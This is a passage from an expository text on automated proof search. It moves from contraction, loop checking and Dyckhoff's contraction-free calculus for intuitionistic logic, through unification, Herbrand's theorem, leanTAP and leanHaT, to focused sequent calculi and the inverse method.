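It may also need the same implication twice. With contraction built in, the left rule for → becomes:

from Γ, A→B ⇒ A and Γ, B ⇒ C infer Γ, A→B ⇒ C.

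The premise with A on the right keeps a copy of A→B. The other premise doesn't need one, because B is the stronger assumption.

LJ cannot prove p∨¬p, but it can prove ¬¬(p∨¬p), and the proof uses an assumption twice. Write ⊥ for a formula that is always false, treat ¬A as short for A→⊥, and close any branch with ⊥ on the left. Let N stand for ¬(p∨¬p). After one step the goal is N ⇒ ⊥, and the search can continue like this:

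1. N ⇒ ⊥
2. N ⇒ p∨¬p  (using N)
3. N ⇒ ¬p  (choosing the right half)
4. N, p ⇒ ⊥  (right rule for →)
5. N, p ⇒ p∨¬p  (using N again)
6. N, p ⇒ p  (choosing the left half; the branch closes)

Each use of N also has a premise with ⊥ on the left, which closes at once. If the program chooses the left half at line 3, the goal becomes N ⇒ p, and the only possible step is to use N, which leads back to line 2. A program that always tries the left half first will repeat this loop forever. Two goals can also lead back to each other, as *Formula Transformers and Combinatorial Test Generators for Propositional Intuitionistic Theorem Provers* (2019) describes. With the assumptions p→q and q→p, for example, the goal p leads to the goal q, which leads back to p.

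One remedy is loop checking. The program records the sequents on the current branch and abandons the branch when one of them recurs, ignoring the order and number of the assumptions. This loses no theorems, because if a proof contains the same sequent twice on a branch, we can cut out the part between them. It also guarantees termination, since the subformula property allows only finitely many sequents. But Dyckhoff (2014), in *Intuitionistic decision procedures since Gentzen*, calls loop checking messy to reason about and tricky to implement. His survey describes a more efficient version, developed in Bern, that records only the goals that are single letters. Assumptions never disappear in this version, so once the program gains a new one, no earlier sequent can recur and it empties the record. A variant from St Andrews stores more and detects loops earlier, which sometimes cuts the search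 time dramatically but usually increases it slightly.

### Dyckhoff's four rules

Roy Dyckhoff's 1992 paper *Contraction-free sequent calculi for intuitionistic logic* presents a calculus that needs no loop checking. The calculus replaces the left rule for → with four rules, and the form of A determines which one applies to A→B. In the table, E is the goal and p is a propositional letter.

| Form of A | Rule |
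|---|---|
| p | from Γ, p, B ⇒ E infer Γ, p, p→B ⇒ E |
| C∧D | from Γ, C→(D→B) ⇒ E infer Γ, (C∧D)→B ⇒ E |
| C∨D | from Γ, C→B, D→B ⇒ E infer Γ, (C∨D)→B ⇒ E |
| C→D | from Γ, D→B ⇒ C→D and Γ, B ⇒ E infer Γ, (C→D)→B ⇒ E |

When the antecedent is a letter p, the rule is modus ponens, which applies to p→B only once p is among the assumptions. When the antecedent is C∧D or C∨D, the rule replaces the implication with an equivalent formula or pair of formulas. For example, "if C or D, then B" becomes "if C then B" and "if D then B". An implication from ⊥ needs no rule, because it is always true and so adds nothing as an assumption.

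The rule for C→D is less obvious. To use (C→D)→B we must prove C→D, and to do that we assume C and try to derive D. The old rule would keep (C→D)→B available during this derivation. But once we have assumed C, the formulas C→D and D are equivalent, so (C→D)→B is equivalent to D→B, and we can use the shorter formula instead.

These rules never copy the implication they apply to, but they can increase the total length of the formulas, so we need a different measure to show that the search ends. Cuconato (2026), in *Sequent-style tableaux for intuitionistic propositional logic*, checks one rule by rule. Letters and ⊥ have weight 1. The weight of A∨B or A→B is the sum of the weights of A and B plus 1, and the weight of A∧B is the sum plus 2. Every backward step removes at least one formula, and each formula it adds is lighter than one it removed. Such a process must end, however many lighter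 formulas each step adds. There are only finitely many formulas of the heaviest weight and no step can increase their number, so that number eventually stops changing, and the same argument then applies to the next weight down.

Here is the search for ¬¬(p∨¬p) again, from the same starting point, with the weights of all the formulas in each sequent:

| Sequent | Weights |
|---|---|
| (p∨¬p)→⊥ ⇒ ⊥ | 7, 1 |
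| p→⊥, (p→⊥)→⊥ ⇒ ⊥ | 3, 5, 1 |
| p→⊥, ⊥→⊥ ⇒ p→⊥ | 3, 3, 3 |
| p→⊥, ⊥→⊥, p ⇒ ⊥ | 3, 3, 1, 1 |
| ⊥, ⊥→⊥, p ⇒ ⊥ | 1, 3, 1, 1 |

The last sequent closes because ⊥ is on the left, and the other premise of the step from the second row to the third closes for the same reason. The program never has a choice, so it cannot enter the loop. In the first step the sum of the weights rises from 8 to 9, so the sum would not work as the measure. The rule for C∧D needs the extra weight for ∧, because if ∧ added only 1, (C∧D)→B and C→(D→B) would weigh the same.

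In his survey, Dyckhoff credits the calculus to the Russian logician N. N. Vorob'ev, whose work he and Jörg Hudelmaier rediscovered and refined about 40 years later. The calculus proves exactly the same sequents as LJ, though this is hard to prove. In 2018 Dyckhoff published a much shorter proof in a correction to *Contraction-free sequent calculi for intuitionistic logic*.

With this calculus, the program may still have to backtrack, because the rule for C→D and the rules that choose one half of a disjunction are not invertible. In 2014 Dyckhoff listed finding a simple calculus that terminates without backtracking as an open problem. The present calculus also lacks the subformula property, since D→B is not a subformula of (C→D)→B. Some logicians object to this on philosophical grounds, but it does not harm the search, because the weights already keep the search finite.

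### Polynomial space

Deciding intuitionistic propositional logic is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of decision problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and it contains both NP and co-NP. According to Dyckhoff's survey, Richard Ladner's 1977 work implies that the problem is in PSPACE, and Statman proved in 1979 that it is as hard as any problem in the class. Santos and colleagues report that the problem remains PSPACE-complete for formulas whose only connective is →.

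Švejdar (2006), in *On sequent calculi for intuitionistic propositional logic*, showed that Dyckhoff's 1992 procedure runs in polynomial space. Hudelmaier reduced the space needed to O(n log n) for a formula of size n. The rules for C∨D and C→D put two copies of a formula into a premise, so Hudelmaier introduced a new letter to abbreviate the formula and copied the letter instead.

Intuitionistic countermodels are also more complicated. A single row of a truth table is not always enough, and a countermodel may need several stages of knowledge, like the mathematician's two days for Peirce's law. If every unprovable formula had a countermodel of polynomial size, that countermodel could serve as a certificate of unprovability. Intuitionistic provability would then be in co-NP, and PSPACE would equal co-NP.

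### Orthologic

A program can avoid exponential search by using a weaker logic. Orthologic keeps many laws of classical logic, including the excluded middle and ¬¬A = A, but drops the distributive law, which lets us infer (p∧q)∨(p∧r) from p∧(q∨r). Its sequent calculus resembles LK, except that a sequent may contain at most two formulas across both sides. Distributivity fails because of this limit. The classical proof breaks p∧(q∨r) into p and q∨r and keeps both alongside the goal, which makes three formulas. Orthologic allows only two, and the goal doesn't follow from p alone or from q∨r alone.

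The restriction also limits the number of possible sequents in a search. Orthologic has cut elimination, so the search needs only subformulas of the goal. If the goal has n subformulas, each of the two places in a sequent is either empty or holds one subformula marked as left or right, which gives at most (2n+1)² sequents. In LK, by contrast, the number of possible sequents is exponential in n.

A simple recursive search for orthologic still takes exponential time because it solves the same sequents repeatedly on different branches. Memoization avoids this by storing each answer in a table and looking it up when the same sequent recurs. The program then solves each sequent at most once, so the number it has to solve grows only with n².

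Guilloud and Pit-Claudel wrote such a program in the proof assistant Coq and used Coq to prove it correct (*Verified and Optimized Implementation of Orthologic Proof Search*, 2025). When they formalized cut elimination, they found that an earlier published proof had missed a case involving contraction.

How the table is stored greatly affects the speed. With a plain list, the program compares a sequent with the stored ones in turn, and the total time grows roughly as n⁵. A balanced search tree reduces this to about n³, but the program still spends time comparing long formulas symbol by symbol. The fastest verified version instead gives each subformula of the input a number and compares the numbers, which reduces the time to about n². Two copies of the same subformula get different numbers, so the program sometimes misses a stored answer, but it never uses a wrong one.

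Guilloud and Pit-Claudel timed the versions on a 30-variable equation stating that (x₁∨x₂)∧(x₃∨x₄)∧… keeps its value if we swap the two variables in every pair.

| Program | Mean time (seconds) |
|---|---|
| btauto, Coq's standard solver for such equations | 20.94 |
| Memoization with a list | 9.44 |
| Memoization with a search tree | 0.23 |
| Search tree and numbered subformulas | 0.17 |
| Unverified version in the language OCaml | 0.05 |

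The OCaml version has no correctness proof, so it outputs a proof of each result for Coq to check. These proofs can grow with n², whereas the proofs from the fastest verified version have constant size.

The equation works for orthologic, but many classically valid formulas have no orthologic proof. To cover those, Guilloud and Pit-Claudel built a solver that splits on whether a variable is true or false, simplifies each case by the laws of orthologic, and repeats. The solver can take exponential time because of the splitting, but it was consistently faster than btauto on 80 random formulas with up to 20 variables.

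## Search with quantifiers

Backward search in propositional logic only takes formulas apart, so it eventually runs out of connectives. With quantifiers, the search also has to find terms, and function symbols build new terms from old ones. If f stands for "the mother of", then f(a) is a's mother and f(f(a)) is a's grandmother, so one name and one function symbol give infinitely many terms.

### Fresh names and chosen terms

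To prove ∀x A(x), mathematicians take an arbitrary c and prove A(c). The right rule for ∀ works this way. The left rule for ∃ is similar. If something satisfies A, we can call it c and continue the proof. In both rules, c must be a new name. Logicians call c an eigenvariable and this requirement the eigenvariable condition. Without it, we could derive P(a) ⇒ ∀x P(x) from the axiom P(a) ⇒ P(a), and so conclude that everything has a property because a has it. Neither rule requires a choice during backward search, because any new name works as well as any other.

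The right rule for ∃ and the left rule for ∀ allow any term t. To prove ∃x A(x), the program has to supply an example, and its first guess may be wrong. Provers therefore use a version of the rule with contraction built in, which keeps the quantified formula for another attempt:

from Γ ⇒ Δ, ∃x A(x), A(t) infer Γ ⇒ Δ, ∃x A(x).

The left rule for ∀ keeps its formula in the same way. This makes both rules invertible, because the premise contains everything in the conclusion. But the premise is larger than the conclusion, so we can no longer count connectives to show that the search ends.

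### Trying every term

The earliest first-order provers went through the terms one by one. Davis and Putnam's *A Computing Procedure for Quantification Theory* (1960) describes such a procedure, which tries to refute the negation of the goal. Suppose the negation is ∀x ∀y R(x, f(x), y), where R is a quantifier-free formula. The program lists the instances R(a, f(a), a), R(a, f(a), f(a)), R(f(a), f(f(a)), a) and so on, and tests from time to time whether the instances so far are inconsistent, as they eventually will be if the goal is valid.

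Paul Gilmore had written such a program for the IBM 704. It ran for 21 minutes on one formula without a result. Davis and Putnam solved the same formula by hand in 30 minutes, using a better test for propositional contradictions, and concluded that the propositional test was the main obstacle. Davis (2001), in *The Early History of Automated Deduction*, called this conclusion "rather naive". The new test was very efficient on a computer, but the program still could not prove anything very interesting because it generated too many useless terms.

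An example in Robinson's *A Machine-Oriented Logic Based on the Resolution Principle* (1965) shows how many instances there can be. It has two assumptions, one of the form Q(…) and the other of the form ¬Q(…), and one instance of each is enough for a contradiction. But the terms in those instances have function symbols nested five deep. Robinson estimates that there are about 10⁶⁴ terms up to that depth, which give about 10²⁵⁶ instances to test.

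### Metavariables

In 1960 Dag Prawitz proposed that a prover should not generate a term until it needs one, and Davis credits most later progress to this idea. Instead of guessing t, the prover inserts a metavariable, a placeholder whose value it chooses later. Here is the search for the proof about library books from the first section, leaving out the spare copies of quantified formulas:

1. ∀x (L(x)→D(x)), L(a) ⇒ ∃x D(x)
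2. ∀x (L(x)→D(x)), L(a) ⇒ D(Y)  (right rule for ∃, backward from 1)
3. L(X)→D(X), L(a) ⇒ D(Y)  (left rule for ∀, backward from 2)
4. L(a) ⇒ D(Y), L(X)  (left rule for →, backward from 3)
5. D(X), L(a) ⇒ D(Y)  (the other premise of the same step)

Setting X to a makes line 4 an axiom, apart from weakening. This value applies wherever X occurs, so line 5 becomes D(a), L(a) ⇒ D(Y), which closes if Y is also set to a. The prover never tries any other term. However, a value that closes one branch can make another impossible to close, so the prover may have to backtrack. The section on connection tableaux covers this problem.

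### Unification

Unification finds values for metavariables that make two expressions identical. Robinson's algorithm works as follows.

1. If the expressions are identical, stop and report success.
2. Otherwise, find the first place where they differ, and take the two subexpressions that begin there.
3. If one of these is a metavariable that does not occur in the other, replace it everywhere with the other and return to step 1.
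4. If not, stop and report failure.

For example, here is how it unifies R(X, f(Y)) with R(g(Y), f(a)):

| First expression | Second expression | Difference | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| R(X, f(Y)) | R(g(Y), f(a)) | X and g(Y) | X becomes g(Y) |
| R(g(Y), f(Y)) | R(g(Y), f(a)) | Y and a | Y becomes a |
| R(g(a), f(a)) | R(g(a), f(a)) | none | |

The algorithm always stops, because each replacement eliminates a metavariable.

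The condition in step 3 that the metavariable must not occur in the other subexpression is called the occurs check. For example, to match P(X, X) with P(Y, f(Y)), the algorithm replaces X with Y and then has to match Y with f(Y). If it replaced Y with f(Y), it would next have to match f(Y) with f(f(Y)), and so on without end. No finite term equals f of itself, so the algorithm should report failure.

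Robinson also proved that the result is the most general solution, meaning that we can obtain any other solution by filling in the remaining metavariables. To unify P(X) with P(f(Y)), for example, the algorithm sets X to f(Y) and leaves Y open. A program that chose Y = a here might need Y = b on another branch.

### A formula that needs two copies

The formula ∃x (P(x)→∀y P(y)) is often called the drinker paradox. If P means "is drinking", the formula means that there is somebody in the pub such that, if that person is drinking, everybody is. It is valid. If everybody is drinking, we can pick anyone. If somebody isn't, we can pick that person, and the implication is true because its first half is false.

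No single term t is enough for a proof in LK, because P(t)→∀y P(y) is not valid for any t. The proof has to use the existential formula twice. Write E for the whole formula:

1. ⇒ E
2. ⇒ E, P(X)→∀y P(y)  (right rule for ∃, backward from 1)
3. P(X) ⇒ E, ∀y P(y)  (right rule for →, backward from 2)
4. P(X) ⇒ E, P(f(X))  (right rule for ∀, backward from 3)
5. P(X) ⇒ E, P(f(X)), P(Z)→∀y P(y)  (right rule for ∃ again, backward from 4)
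6. P(X), P(Z) ⇒ E, P(f(X)), ∀y P(y)  (right rule for →, backward from 5)

In line 4, the right rule for ∀ requires a fresh name. But we haven't chosen X yet, and if we later set X to that name, the name would not have been fresh. The prover therefore writes the name as f(X), where f is a new function symbol. This Skolem term records that the name depends on X. The occurs check now prevents the prover from closing line 4 by unifying P(X) with P(f(X)). In line 6, the prover can set Z to f(X), which puts P(f(X)) on both sides.

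To turn this into an ordinary LK proof, we choose any name a for X and a new name c for f(X). We then instantiate the first copy of the existential formula with a and the second with c.

A prover that used plain names instead of Skolem terms could prove false claims. Let R(x, y) mean "x admires y", and consider the sequent ∀x ∃y R(x, y) ⇒ ∃y ∀x R(x, y), which means that if everybody admires somebody, then there is somebody whom everybody admires. This is false when there are two people who each admire only themselves. With plain names c and d, the search would reach R(X, c) ⇒ R(d, Y) and close it with X = d and Y = c. With Skolem terms, it reaches R(X, f(X)) ⇒ R(g(X, Y), Y), and unification fails because X occurs in g(X, Y).

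Provers differ in which metavariables they list in a Skolem term. *Implementing the First-Order Logic of Here and There* (Otten and Schaub, 2026) lists all those in the sequent, as the proof above does. *The Sequent Calculus of the KeY Tool* (Hähnle and Schmitt, 2015), a tutorial on a verifier for Java programs, lists only those in the quantified formula. Since ∀y P(y) contains no metavariable, the tutorial's rule puts a plain constant c in line 4, and the search can stop there with X = c. This is sound because we can let c stand for somebody who isn't drinking, if there is such a person, whatever X is. Moving the inner quantifier outward gives the equivalent formula ∃x ∀y (P(x)→P(y)), but then ∀y (P(X)→P(y)) contains X, so both rules produce f(X) and need two copies.

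### Herbrand's theorem

The French logician Jacques Herbrand proved in 1930 that finitely many copies are always enough. In its simplest form, the theorem concerns a formula ∃x A(x) where A has no quantifiers. The formula is valid if and only if there are finitely many terms t₁, …, tₙ for which

A(t₁) ∨ … ∨ A(tₙ)

is valid in propositional logic. We can see why from cut-free proofs. A proof is finite, so it uses the right rule for ∃ finitely many times, and the instances it introduces make up the disjunction. Conversely, each instance implies ∃x A(x).

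Other formulas can be brought into this form by moving the quantifiers to the front and replacing the universally quantified variables with Skolem terms. The second version of the drinker paradox becomes ∃x (P(x)→P(f(x))), and two instances are enough:

(P(a)→P(f(a))) ∨ (P(f(a))→P(f(f(a)))).

If P(f(a)) is true, the first half is true, and if it is false, the second half is.

The theorem gives no bound on the number of instances a formula needs, and no program that halts on every formula can compute an upper bound for all the valid ones. Suppose such a program existed. Given a formula, we would compute the bound n and write out A(X₁) ∨ … ∨ A(Xₙ) with a separate metavariable in each copy. Propositional search splits this disjunction into finitely many branches, each with finitely many pairs of atomic formulas that might close it. We could try every combination of pairs, using unification to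 check whether one set of values closes all the branches. The formula would be valid if and only if some combination worked, so we could decide validity for every first-order formula, which Church proved impossible.

### Confirming valid formulas and rejecting invalid ones

A program that tries one copy, then two, then three will therefore find a proof of every valid formula, but it may run forever on a formula that is not valid. Logicians call such a problem semi-decidable, meaning that a program can confirm every valid formula but no program can also reject every invalid one. A separate program that recognizes every invalid formula is also impossible, because we could run it alongside the first and always find out whether a formula is valid.

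Programs can still reject many invalid formulas. Robinson considers the assumptions Q(a) and ∀x (Q(x)→Q(f(x))), which do not contradict each other. A simple search derives Q(f(a)), Q(f(f(a))) and so on without end. To avoid this, Robinson deletes any assumption containing a part that nothing in the other assumptions could contradict. The second assumption can be deleted because Q(a) cannot contradict Q(f(x)). Q(a) is then the only assumption left, so it can be deleted too, and the program can stop and report that there is no contradiction. By Church's theorem, some invalid formulas will go undetected however many such tests we add. If a prover has run for an hour without finding a proof, the formula may be invalid, or the proof may need one more copy of a quantified formula.

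### Semantic tableaux

The method of trees that Boolos compared with natural deduction is also known as the method of semantic tableaux. Here is the tableau for the drinker paradox, which starts from the negation of the formula:

1. ¬∃x (P(x)→∀y P(y))
2. ¬(P(X)→∀y P(y))  (from 1)
3. P(X)  (from 2)
4. ¬∀y P(y)  (from 2)
5. ¬P(f(X))  (from 4)
6. ¬(P(Z)→∀y P(y))  (from 1 again)
7. P(Z)  (from 6)

Lines 5 and 7 contradict each other if Z is f(X).

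The tableau is the sequent proof in another notation. A formula on the left of a sequent appears unchanged in the tableau, and a formula on the right appears with a negation sign. A sequent rule with two premises becomes a fork, and an axiom becomes a contradiction on a branch. Hähnle and Schmitt attribute the differences to notation, data structures and the treatment of negation. A tableau is shorter because it lists each formula once, while a sequent proof repeats every unchanged formula on the next line.

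### Iterative deepening

A program can fail to find a proof even in a complete calculus if it keeps making the same choice. With the goal ∀x P(x), q∧r ⇒ q, a program that always works on the quantified formula will add P(X₁), P(X₂), P(X₃) and so on, and never take q∧r apart. A simple solution is to put a quantified formula at the back of a queue each time the program uses it.

The choice of unifier can also make the program search forever. Hähnle and Schmitt give an example that amounts to P(0), ∀x (P(x)→P(s(x))) ⇒ P(s(s(0))), where s(x) is the number after x. The program can set X₁ to 0 and derive P(s(0)). Setting X₂ to s(0) would then finish the proof, but if the program always picks the first value that closes a branch, it may keep picking 0 and deriving P(s(0)) forever.

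Iterative deepening solves the problem by limiting the number of metavariables on each branch. Under a fixed limit there are only finitely many attempts, so the program can backtrack through all of them. If they all fail, it raises the limit by one and starts again. In the example, limit 1 fails. With limit 2, the program may try X₂ = 0 first, but it reaches the limit, backtracks and tries s(0). Every proof has a finite number of metavariables, so the limit eventually becomes high enough. The program repeats its earlier work in every round, but it has to store only one attempt at a time.

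### leanTAP

Beckert and Posegga (1994), in *leanTAP*, put this whole method into five clauses of Prolog, a programming language with unification and backtracking built in. According to the *leanTAP* home page, the shortest version takes up 360 bytes. The program tries to refute the negated goal. It expects Skolem terms in place of existential quantifiers, and negation signs only in front of atomic formulas. This leaves five cases:

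| Current formula | What the program does |
|---|---|
| A∧B | Works on A and puts B on the waiting list |
| A∨B | Closes a branch with A, then a branch with B |
| ∀x A(x) | Backtracks if the branch is at its limit; otherwise puts the formula at the end of the waiting list and works on A(X), with X new |
| Atomic or negated atomic | Looks for an earlier formula on the branch that contradicts it after unification |
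| The same, but no contradiction leads to a proof | Stores it on the branch and takes the next formula from the waiting list |

leanTAP backtracks only over whether to close a branch and which earlier formula to close it with. It never reconsiders the order in which it expands formulas, so if it put ∀x A(x) back at the front of the list, it would copy that formula until it hit the limit, however high. Prolog's standard unification omits the occurs check, so leanTAP has to call a version that includes it. Beckert and Posegga show in *Logic Programming as a Basis for Lean Automated Deduction* that two more clauses add iterative deepening. They also argue that such a short program is easy to verify, whereas a prover with thousands of lines of C is hard or impossible to verify in practice.

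Beckert and Posegga tested leanTAP on 30 problems from Francis Jeffry Pelletier's well-known collection. It solved 29, each within about a fifth of a second on a 1990s workstation. Problem 18, ∃x ∀y (P(x)→P(y)), needed a limit of 2, as expected. leanTAP failed on problem 34, which needs a limit above 12. With a limit of 4, it had not finished after 30 minutes. A slightly longer version of the program solved the problem in about a tenth of a second.

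### leanHaT

New provers in this style still appear, such as Otten and Schaub's leanHaT (2026), a Prolog program for the logic of here and there (HT), which lies between intuitionistic and classical logic. A propositional formula is valid in HT if it always gets value 1 in the three-valued table used earlier for Peirce's law. The mathematician's two days in that example correspond to "here" and "there". HT matters for answer set programming, in which programmers describe a problem by logical rules and a solver finds the solutions. If two sets of rules are equivalent in HT, a programmer can replace one with the other inside any larger program without changing the solutions.

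The first part of leanHaT is a table of 26 Prolog clauses. Each of them gives the form of a formula, the side of the sequent it is on, and the formulas to add to each premise. For example, the clause for → on the right encodes this rule:

from Γ, A ⇒ Δ, B and Γ, ¬B ⇒ Δ, ¬A infer Γ ⇒ Δ, A→B.

An implication can fail on either of the two days, so its rule has one premise for each day. The rules come from a calculus by Grigori Mints, with one correction, because the published version could prove ¬p∨¬(p∨p), which is not valid in HT.

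The second part is the search loop, which takes 16 lines.

1. Look for two formulas that close the branch after unification with the occurs check.
2. If there are none, take a rule from the table that fits some formula in the sequent. The rules that add metavariables come last.
3. If the rule adds no metavariable, commit to it, since it is invertible. If it does add one, check that the branch is below the limit.
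4. Insert the new metavariable or Skolem term, then prove each premise in the same way.

If the search fails, leanHaT raises the limit and starts again. But if the goal contains no quantifier that would need a metavariable, a higher limit cannot help, so the program reports that the goal is not valid. leanHaT is a decision procedure for this part of the logic, which includes all propositional formulas. It also proves ∃x ∀y (P(x)→P(y)), although the HT proof that Otten and Schaub give uses three copies of the formula instead of two.

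Otten and Schaub ran several provers on 2,550 first-order problems, with ten seconds per problem. Two of the provers in the table below use connection calculi, which choose each step so that it contradicts something already in the proof.

| Prover | Logic | Method | Problems proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| leanHaT | HT | sequents | 378 |
| nanoCoP-i-HT | HT | connections, with added axioms | 626 |
| leanTAP | classical | tableaux | 516 |
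| nanoCoP | classical | connections | 1,086 |

leanHaT also showed that 31 problems were not valid. It found 345 of its 378 proofs within the first second and only 33 in the other nine, and Otten and Schaub expect that more time would add few. The numbers for the two logics are not directly comparable, because some classically valid problems are not valid in HT. Within each logic, though, the connection prover did much better. The HT one did so even though it is probably incomplete: it misses ∃y (∃x P(x)→P(y)), which leanHaT proves easily. Otten and Schaub attribute the advantage of connection provers to how they choose steps. A sequent prover applies whatever rule fits the formulas in front of it, whether or not the result helps to close a branch.

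## Focusing and forward search

A prover that searches backward can waste most of its time on proofs that differ only in the order of their steps. If two steps work on different formulas and neither needs the result of the other, they can usually be done in either order. Ten such steps on one branch can be arranged in 3,628,800 orders. When every rule is invertible, the prover needs to try only one order. With non-invertible rules it has to backtrack, and it may repeat the same ten steps in many different orders, failing each time for the same reason.

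*Proof Outlines as Proof Certificates* (Blanco and Miller, 2015) gives an example in LJ with a hundred assumptions and the goal ∃x ∃y (p(x,y) ∨ (q(x,y) ∨ r(x,y))). If the proof must reduce this goal to q(t,s) for some terms t and s, it needs four steps, two for the quantifiers and two for the disjunctions. Before each step the program can work on the goal or any of the hundred assumptions, so it must find one path among 101⁴, or about 104 million.

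Focusing is a search discipline that requires a program to finish with a formula once it has started on it. The program then chooses among the 101 formulas only once. If it picks the goal, it only has to decide which of p, q and r to keep and which terms to use, and metavariables can postpone the choice of terms.

### Polarity and the two phases

The French computer scientist Jean-Marc Andreoli published the first focused proof system for a full logic in 1992, according to Miller (2011), in *Sequent Calculus*. The logic was linear logic, which restricts how often a proof may use an assumption. Andreoli's search alternates between two phases:

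- In the negative phase, the prover applies invertible rules in any order until none is left to apply. It never has to undo any of these steps.
- In the positive phase, the prover picks one formula and keeps taking it apart, making choices where it must. The phase ends when the branch closes or when the prover reaches a part that has an invertible rule.

A connective is negative if its right rule is invertible and positive if it isn't. ∀ is negative because its right rule works with any new name, and ∃ is positive because the prover has to find the right term. In classical logic, ∧ and ∨ have both versions. The right rule for ∨ in the first section keeps both halves of the disjunction and is invertible, while a rule that keeps only one half is not. LKF, the focused system for classical logic that Chuck Liang and Dale Miller published in 2009, has both rules, with the connectives written as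 ∨⁻ and ∨⁺. They mean the same thing, and the sign only determines how the prover treats the formula.

LKF keeps every formula on the right of the sequent arrow, so we can leave the arrow out. We move an assumption A to the right as ¬A, replace A→B with ¬A∨B, and push negations inward until they apply only to atomic formulas. A literal is an atomic formula or its negation. Literals have polarity too. The user chooses whether an atomic formula is positive or negative, and its negation has the opposite polarity.

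A sequent Θ ⇑ Γ belongs to the negative phase. Γ contains the formulas that the prover still has to take apart, and Θ is a store for the ones it has set aside. A sequent Θ ⇓ B belongs to the positive phase, with B in focus. These are the main rules:

| Rule | From | Infer |
|---|---|---|
| ∧⁻ | Θ ⇑ Γ, A and Θ ⇑ Γ, B | Θ ⇑ Γ, A∧⁻B |
| ∨⁻ | Θ ⇑ Γ, A, B | Θ ⇑ Γ, A∨⁻B |
| ∀ | Θ ⇑ Γ, A(c), where c is new | Θ ⇑ Γ, ∀x A(x) |
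| Store | Θ, C ⇑ Γ | Θ ⇑ Γ, C |
| Decide | Θ, P ⇓ P | Θ, P ⇑ (nothing left) |
| ∧⁺ | Θ ⇓ A and Θ ⇓ B | Θ ⇓ A∧⁺B |
| ∨⁺ | Θ ⇓ A, or Θ ⇓ B | Θ ⇓ A∨⁺B |
| ∃ | Θ ⇓ A(t) | Θ ⇓ ∃x A(x) |
| Release | Θ ⇑ N | Θ ⇓ N |
| Init | (no premise) | Θ, ¬L ⇓ L |

Here C is a positive formula or a negative literal, P is any positive formula, N is any negative formula, and L is a positive literal. Contraction happens only in the decide rule, which leaves a copy of P in the store, and weakening happens only in init. The prover therefore never copies a negative formula.

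### One formula with two sets of signs

Miller's example is the formula (p∨B)∨¬p, which is valid whatever B is. Let B be (a₁∧b₁) ∨ (a₂∧b₂) ∨ … ∨ (a₂₀∧b₂₀), and let p be a positive atom.

If we make every connective negative, the prover has no choices until it has taken the whole formula apart. But each of the twenty conjunctions splits every branch in two, so the negative phase ends with 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 sequents. Each contains both p and ¬p and closes, but only in the positive phase, because LKF doesn't close branches earlier. The procedure for propositional logic described earlier can avoid producing so many sequents because it closes a branch as soon as a letter appears on both sides.

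If we make every connective positive, the proof has nine lines. Write F for the whole formula:

1. ⇑ F
2. F ⇑  (store)
3. F ⇓ F  (decide)
4. F ⇓ ¬p  (∨⁺, keeping the right half)
5. F ⇑ ¬p  (release)
6. F, ¬p ⇑  (store)
7. F, ¬p ⇓ F  (decide)
8. F, ¬p ⇓ p∨⁺B  (∨⁺, keeping the left half)
9. F, ¬p ⇓ p  (∨⁺, keeping the left half; the branch closes by init)

The prover chooses between two halves three times, without ever decomposing B. It must focus on F, the only positive formula in the store. If it chooses p in the first round, it fails immediately because ¬p is not yet in the store. If it chooses B, it may waste more time before backtracking.

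Liang and Miller proved that LKF is complete, which means that every valid first-order formula has an LKF proof, whichever signs we choose. A formula with n occurrences of ∧ and ∨ can be signed in 2ⁿ ways, and either all of these versions have proofs or none do. A prover can therefore search only for focused proofs without losing any theorems, though the focused proofs may not be short.

### Synthetic rules

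Suppose the assumptions include (a∧b)→c. In LKF this formula appears on the right as its negation, a∧b∧¬c. We make both conjunctions and the atoms a, b and c positive. If the prover focuses on the formula, it gets three branches. The branches for a and b have a positive literal in focus, so they must close immediately, which is possible only if ¬a and ¬b are already in the store. On the third branch, ¬c is negative, so the prover releases and stores it.

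Nothing else can happen once the prover has picked this formula, so we can replace the whole sequence with one larger rule. Since ¬a on the right is the same as a on the left, the rule in ordinary notation is:

from Γ, a, b, c ⇒ Δ infer Γ, a, b ⇒ Δ.

A synthetic rule, or macro-rule, can be read backward to let the prover add a fact c when it already has the facts a and b.

If we make the three atoms negative instead, the same formula produces a different rule. Now ¬c is the positive literal, so its branch must close immediately, which requires c to be in the store as something to prove. The prover releases and stores a and b, and they become new goals:

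from Γ ⇒ Δ, c, a and Γ ⇒ Δ, c, b infer Γ ⇒ Δ, c.

With positive atoms the prover reasons forward from facts, and with negative atoms it reasons backward from the goal. This choice can greatly affect the running time. Miller mentions a definition of the Fibonacci numbers, each of which is the sum of the two before it, that runs in linear time under one assignment of signs to atoms and in exponential time under the other. To find the 30th number by working backward, a program needs the 29th and the 28th, and it needs the 28th again to find the 29th. Unless it stores its answers, it has to solve 1,664,079 goals. Working forward from the first two numbers takes 28 additions.

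With well-chosen synthetic rules there may be almost nothing left to search. Burel (2020), in *Linking Focusing and Resolution with Selection*, considers the definition of a subset, under which u ⊆ v means that every element of u is an element of v. Let d(u,v) be a Skolem term for an element of u that is not in v, if there is one. Burel's rules for refuting a set of assumptions then amount to the following:

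| If the assumptions include | the prover may |
|---|---|
| u ⊆ v and t ∈ u | add t ∈ v |
| ¬(u ⊆ v) | add d(u,v) ∈ u |
| ¬(u ⊆ v) and d(u,v) ∈ v | close the branch |

To prove that a ⊆ b and b ⊆ c imply a ⊆ c, the prover assumes a ⊆ b, b ⊆ c and ¬(a ⊆ c). Let d stand for d(a,c). The prover adds d ∈ a, then d ∈ b, then d ∈ c, and closes the branch. No other proof is possible with these rules.

Burel lets each occurrence of an atom have its own polarity, whereas in LKF an atom has the same polarity everywhere. This freedom can make the search incomplete. For example, the assumptions p∨q, ¬p∨q and ¬q contradict each other, but suppose the polarities let the prover use p∨q only if it already has ¬p, and ¬p∨q only if it already has p. It has neither, so it can't use either formula and there is no proof. Anyone who chooses polarities per occurrence therefore has to prove completeness separately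 for the theory in question.

### The inverse method

Unlike the procedures described so far, which start from the goal, the inverse method starts from axioms and derives new sequents until it reaches the goal. Pfenning (2004), in *Automated Theorem Proving*, credits it to the Soviet logician Sergei Maslov, who introduced it in 1964.

A cut-free proof contains only subformulas of the goal, so a program that applies the rules forward from axioms can ignore all other formulas. Without this restriction the search would be hopeless, because there are infinitely many axioms A ⇒ A. The program can also track which side of the arrow each subformula can appear on. If a∧b can occur only as an assumption, for example, the program never uses the right rule for ∧ to derive it.

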